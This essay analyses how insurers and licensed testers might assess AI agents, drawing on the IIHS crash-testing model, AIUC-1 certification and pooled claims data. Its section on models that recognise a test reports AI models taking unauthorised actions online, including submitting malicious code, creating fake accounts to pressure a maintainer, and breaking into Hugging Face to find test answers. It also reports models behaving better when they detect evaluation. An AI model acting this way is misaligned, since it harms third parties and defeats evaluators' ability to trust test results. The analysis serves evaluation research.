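A government that supported AI developers only if they met a safety standard would need a way to test their models. Several writers think IIHS shows how to organise that testing, but they disagree about who should pay for it. Nobody has yet shown that a test can measure an AI model's safety as well as a crash test measures a car's.

### Who would pay and who would test

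In The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposes what he calls an emerging risk regulator, modelled on IIHS. It would test AI and other risky new technologies and publish the results in a form buyers could use. Frazier argues that courts, presidents and Congress have made ambitious federal safety rules very hard to adopt, so such a body could get results sooner than a new agency.

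Frazier leaves open who would fund the body and which tests it would run. He expects it to require companies to take its tests, but a private nonprofit has no power to do that. IIHS can buy a car and crash it without the carmaker's permission, but an AI tester can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

Weil would solve the problem of access with a law requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would test their models or hire specialists to do it, and could refuse to continue cover unless the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that the insurer could pay claims, neither of which requires much knowledge of AI. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

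CSIS prefers independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper, developed the idea. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five such organisations for a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. Companies whose systems pass can use the result as evidence if somebody sues them. A bill in Ohio would presume that a verified company wasn't liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for. A draft federal bill would have made the largest developers hire a verifier every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July.

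Trout and colleagues propose the body closest to IIHS, a joint safety research organization formed by insurers and reinsurers. It would study failures that spread among many AI agents and develop protections against them, such as a circuit breaker that halts a group of misbehaving agents, much as stock exchanges halt trading. They estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study failures among multiple agents full time. The organization might be very useful even if it never rated a product.

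| Arrangement | Who pays | Who tests | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Car insurers | IIHS, sometimes using carmakers' data | Everyone | Buyers may choose another car |
| Emerging risk regulator | Not specified | The new body | Everyone | Buyers may avoid the product |
| Required liability insurance | Developers, through premiums | Insurers or firms they hire | At least the regulators | Higher premiums, required fixes or loss of cover |
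| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developers | The verifiers | The developer and, under the federal bill, officials | No legal benefit, or possible fines under the federal draft |
| Joint research body | Insurers and reinsurers | The new body | Not specified | Not specified |

Weil's main objection to licensed verifiers is that developers would choose and pay them, so verifiers would compete to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, while a government could license verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Weil thinks that catching a lenient verifier would take expertise that governments lack, which was the reason for using private verifiers.

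An insurer has more to lose from a careless assessment because it pays the claims. But developers would choose their insurer too, and could look for one that asked few questions. Trout and colleagues describe how competition for customers can keep insurers from demanding better safety practices. They think insurers could have required stronger security much earlier if they had agreed on minimum standards before the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. IIHS avoids this conflict because carmakers don't choose or fund it, a feature that Weil's and CSIS's proposals both lack.

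Weil also gives a reason to doubt that informed buyers would be enough. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers helped found in 1894, to test their electrical products. He thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test. But an AI agent that attacks another company's computers may not harm the customer who bought it. Frazier's published results would give that customer little reason to choose a safer agent.

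### The tests that exist

The most developed test linked to insurance is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the insurance start-up AIUC launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. An auditor reviews the certified company's policies and technical safeguards each year, and testers attack the agent every three months.

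The AIUC-1 tests cover problems such as invented answers and unsafe use of software tools, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, is also certified. According to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, so is the coding assistant Cursor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) shows that UiPath, a software company, has been on the Alliance's register since February 2026.

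Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 requires a product to reach set scores. The others require or recommend testing without specifying a passing result. They liken this to the difference between measuring how quickly a car stops and asking whether it has brakes. Three of them work for AIUC, a conflict of interest they disclose, but the distinction is real. IIHS would have had much less influence if it had only checked that carmakers ran crash tests.

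AIUC is much less independent of its customers than IIHS is of carmakers. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Its staff also help applicants fix the gaps they find. The applicant decides which agent to submit and chooses the auditor from firms that AIUC accredits. The standard requires third-party tests, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, but AIUC runs them, so the tester is independent only of the applicant.

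AIUC's founders reply that claims on certified agents would cost their company money. Weil relies on the same incentive, and its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. Claims records would help show whether the tests are strict enough, but no published figures seem to compare claims on certified agents with claims on uncertified ones.

AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. It can show that Dana's freight company has set up its payment agent carefully, but the model's developer doesn't have to change anything for the agent to pass.

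Other insurers make their own assessments. Munich Re evaluated the mortgage-screening model whose performance it insures. Beazley's underwriters ask customers a structured set of questions about how they manage AI and make the answers a condition of cover. Munich Re's approach is much closer to a crash test because it measures what the product does.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year. CSIS complains that the state doesn't license the auditors, set standards for their independence or attach any legal consequence to their findings. Insurers might still use the audits to set a developer's premium, if they can see the results.

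### No joint funding yet

No group of rival insurers appears to be paying for AI tests together. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues, who include people from QBE, Generali and the broker Aon, were still urging insurers to start. According to Intercom, a consortium with more than 50 founding members helps shape AIUC-1. But Intercom is both a technical contributor and a certified company, so the consortium is not equivalent to the insurers who fund IIHS.

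Trout and colleagues blame competition for insurers' reluctance to share claims data. In a new type of insurance, a company with data that its rivals lack can earn unusually high profits, so it has good reason to keep the data to itself. Major cyber insurers formed a joint data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, more than twenty years after the first cyber policies. American antitrust law is a lesser obstacle, because a federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, allows insurers to pool claims data.

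One hope in the report is that insurers will be more willing to share claims data because AI changes so quickly. If the data become outdated within months, no insurer gains a lasting advantage by hoarding them. That is plausible, but data that go out of date so quickly are also worth less to the group, so each insurer has less reason to help pay for collecting them.

The mutual insurer that Trout proposes would avoid the problem of shared funding if it covered all the largest developers, because it would keep the whole benefit of any research it paid for. Car insurers had to find a way to cooperate, but they were already paying for crash injuries, whereas insurers that exclude AI from their policies would save nothing by making it safer.

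### Measuring a harmful result

Crash testers measure physical quantities, such as how far a dummy's chest compresses, and can relate many of them to human injuries. Some AI products also have results that are easy to measure. For example, a lender can eventually compare a model's mortgage decisions with the correct ones. Legal advice and negotiations are much harder to score, because experts may disagree about what the agent should have done.

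Some AI failures are also hard to notice because, as Trout and colleagues point out, an agent may seem to be working normally while giving plausible but wrong answers. A tester therefore needs to know the right answer in advance. Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls with documents alone, because those controls depend on judgement.

Even when the right answer is obvious, one correct response doesn't show that a model is reliable. Trout and colleagues list inconsistent performance on similar tasks among the common failures of AI agents and cite research in which models' abilities improved faster than their consistency. If an agent answers a question correctly 98% of the time and its errors are random, it has only about an 82% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row.

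Results over repeated tries are more useful to an insurer than the result of a single try, because an AI customer-service agent may answer similar questions thousands of times. Crash-test results also vary a little, but a sound car doesn't regularly fail when it is tested again. AI testers have to repeat their tests many times, but repeating a test doesn't destroy the product, as it does in crash testing.

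### From a score to claims

IIHS could eventually check its ratings against road deaths, but insurers have no comparable evidence for AI tests. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores to help set premiums while claims data are scarce. That is reasonable as a start, but somebody has to find out whether agents with better scores cause fewer losses.

An AIUC analysis of public data comes closest to such evidence. From 2023 to 2025, recorded incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Scores on several safety and accuracy benchmarks improved over successive generations of models.

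This fits the idea that better scores mean fewer failures, but people were also learning which tasks AI could handle. According to the analysis, the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The analysis also combines all kinds of AI, while an insurer needs to know whether one agent will have fewer claims than another in the same year. Fewer incidents won't necessarily mean lower costs, because the largest losses seem to be growing.

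### Testing a product that keeps changing

IIHS used one crash test to rate all Chevrolet Blazers from 1995 to 2004 because their design stayed similar enough. By contrast, developers rebuild large parts of the technology behind AI agents every few months, according to Trout and colleagues. AIUC revises its standard every quarter to keep up, so both the agent and the standard can change several times between a company's annual audits.

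Weil answers that a policy would cover the developer for a year, and only a large change, such as a major new training run or a decision to let anyone download the model, would require a new assessment. This seems workable for the contract, but carrying a test score over from one release to the next is riskier because a small update can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's overly flattering model, for example, was an update to an existing product.

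Testers can deal with some of this by automating their work. A laboratory that has written several thousand test conversations can run them again on every new version. Rapid development also helps, because a developer can correct a fault much sooner than a carmaker can redesign a car. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of building a product, releasing it and learning from its use takes about 8 months for AI agents and about 10 years for cars.

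Nobody can speed up the claims in the same way. If a lawsuit arrives a year after an agent's mistake, the developer may have replaced the model several times before the insurer learns that a test missed something. HLDI also has to wait for claims on a new car, but the car is usually still on sale when they arrive.

### Models that recognise a test

Carmakers sometimes strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested. An AI model may behave differently in a test even if its developer does not intend it to.

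The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran into this problem while investigating an incident in its own safety tests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to CSIS. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

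The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so an insurer couldn't rely on a model's own account of what it would do.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may only behave better when a situation looks like a test. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of test runs as tests, testers will record attacks in 2% of runs. A second model that attacks in 2% of all situations will get the same score, although the first would attack five times as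 often in real use.

A model may also try to get the answers to a test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July to look for the solutions to the hacking test they were taking.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and keep them secret. IIHS did something similar when it chose at random which side of a roof to press. But a more capable model may detect details that the testers have overlooked. Claims are a useful check because they come from real use. If two agents have the same test score but one causes many more losses, insurers have good reason to suspect the test. For AI, an equivalent of HLDI might therefore be more important than an equivalent of IIHS.

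### A shared test for a customer-service agent

Shared testing is easiest to start with a narrow product. Suppose ten insurers of equal size cover online retailers whose AI agents can issue refunds. Their claims repeatedly involve an impostor who persuades an agent to refund someone else's order to the impostor's own card.

The insurers jointly pay a laboratory to build a test based on this loss. The laboratory sets up an imitation shop and gives every agent the same orders and refund rules. A simulated impostor asks for a refund, knowing a customer's name and address but not the order number. The laboratory writes 200 versions of this conversation. In some the impostor is angry, and in others he falsely states that an employee has already approved the refund. Each version is run ten times, for 2,000 conversations in total. The result is easy to measure because the agent either sends the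 money or doesn't.

Agent A pays the impostor in 8 of the conversations, and agent B pays him in 40. The insurers can't set premiums from these scores alone, because every test conversation involves an impostor and very few real conversations do.

They therefore compare the scores with a year of claims. During that year, their customers use agents that score about the same as A to handle a million refund requests, and agents that score about the same as B to handle another million. Each successful fraud costs the insurer an average of $3,000.

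| Step | Agents like A | Agents like B |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations in which the impostor gets paid | 0.4% | 2% |
| Claims per million real refund requests | 60 | 180 |
| Expected claims for a retailer with 200,000 requests a year | 12 | 36 |
| Expected cost to the insurer | $36,000 | $108,000 |

Agent B did five times as badly as Agent A in the test but led to only three times as many claims. An insurer that relied on the test alone would have charged B's users too much compared with A's.

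The insurers need to pool their claims to find out how agents like A and B compare. One insurer alone would have seen about 6 claims for agents like A and 18 for agents like B. With so few claims, the true ratio of B's claims to A's could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.6. The ten insurers' combined claims narrow the range to between 2.2 and 4.0.

Some of the difference may come from the retailers, since those that choose agent A might also require an employee to approve large refunds. The insurers would have to adjust for this, much as HLDI adjusts for the age of drivers. They would also need an accurate count of refund requests, because a busy retailer will have more claims even with a good agent.

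Excluding the insurer's running costs, a retailer with 200,000 requests would pay $72,000 less a year to insure agent A. Even if B's maker charged $50,000 less, the retailer would save $22,000 by choosing A. B's maker would have a strong reason to improve its agent. It might do so by training the agent on the 200 published versions, so the laboratory would have to keep some versions secret and write new ones each year.

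### Where this would break for a general model

A general model may answer refund requests in one business, write software in another and give medical advice in a third. A good score on refund requests shows little about how well the model does the other two jobs. The laboratory would need a separate test for each type of loss, and users could find new uses for the model faster than the laboratory could write tests.

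The score is also specific to how a business has set up its agent. If one retailer limits refunds to $50 and another has no limit, the same model can cause very different losses. Insurers could partly solve this by comparing many agents built on each model. If agents built on one model consistently had more claims, insurers could publish the comparison, as HLDI does for makes of car. The model's developer would then have a reason to respond, even though it hadn't bought a policy from any of the insurers.

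Very rare harms are harder to test for. Even if an agent passed all 2,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 failures in a million real conversations. Testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. Both calculations assume that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Insurers would also have no claims to check the result against for a catastrophe that has never happened.

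Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks and wants the government to keep watching those directly. But he argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as closer monitoring of agents and stronger barriers around models during testing, would also make catastrophes less likely. Insurers could jointly test some of these precautions without trying to predict everything a general model might do. For example, they could pay experts to try to get past each developer's safeguards and publish how often the experts succeed.
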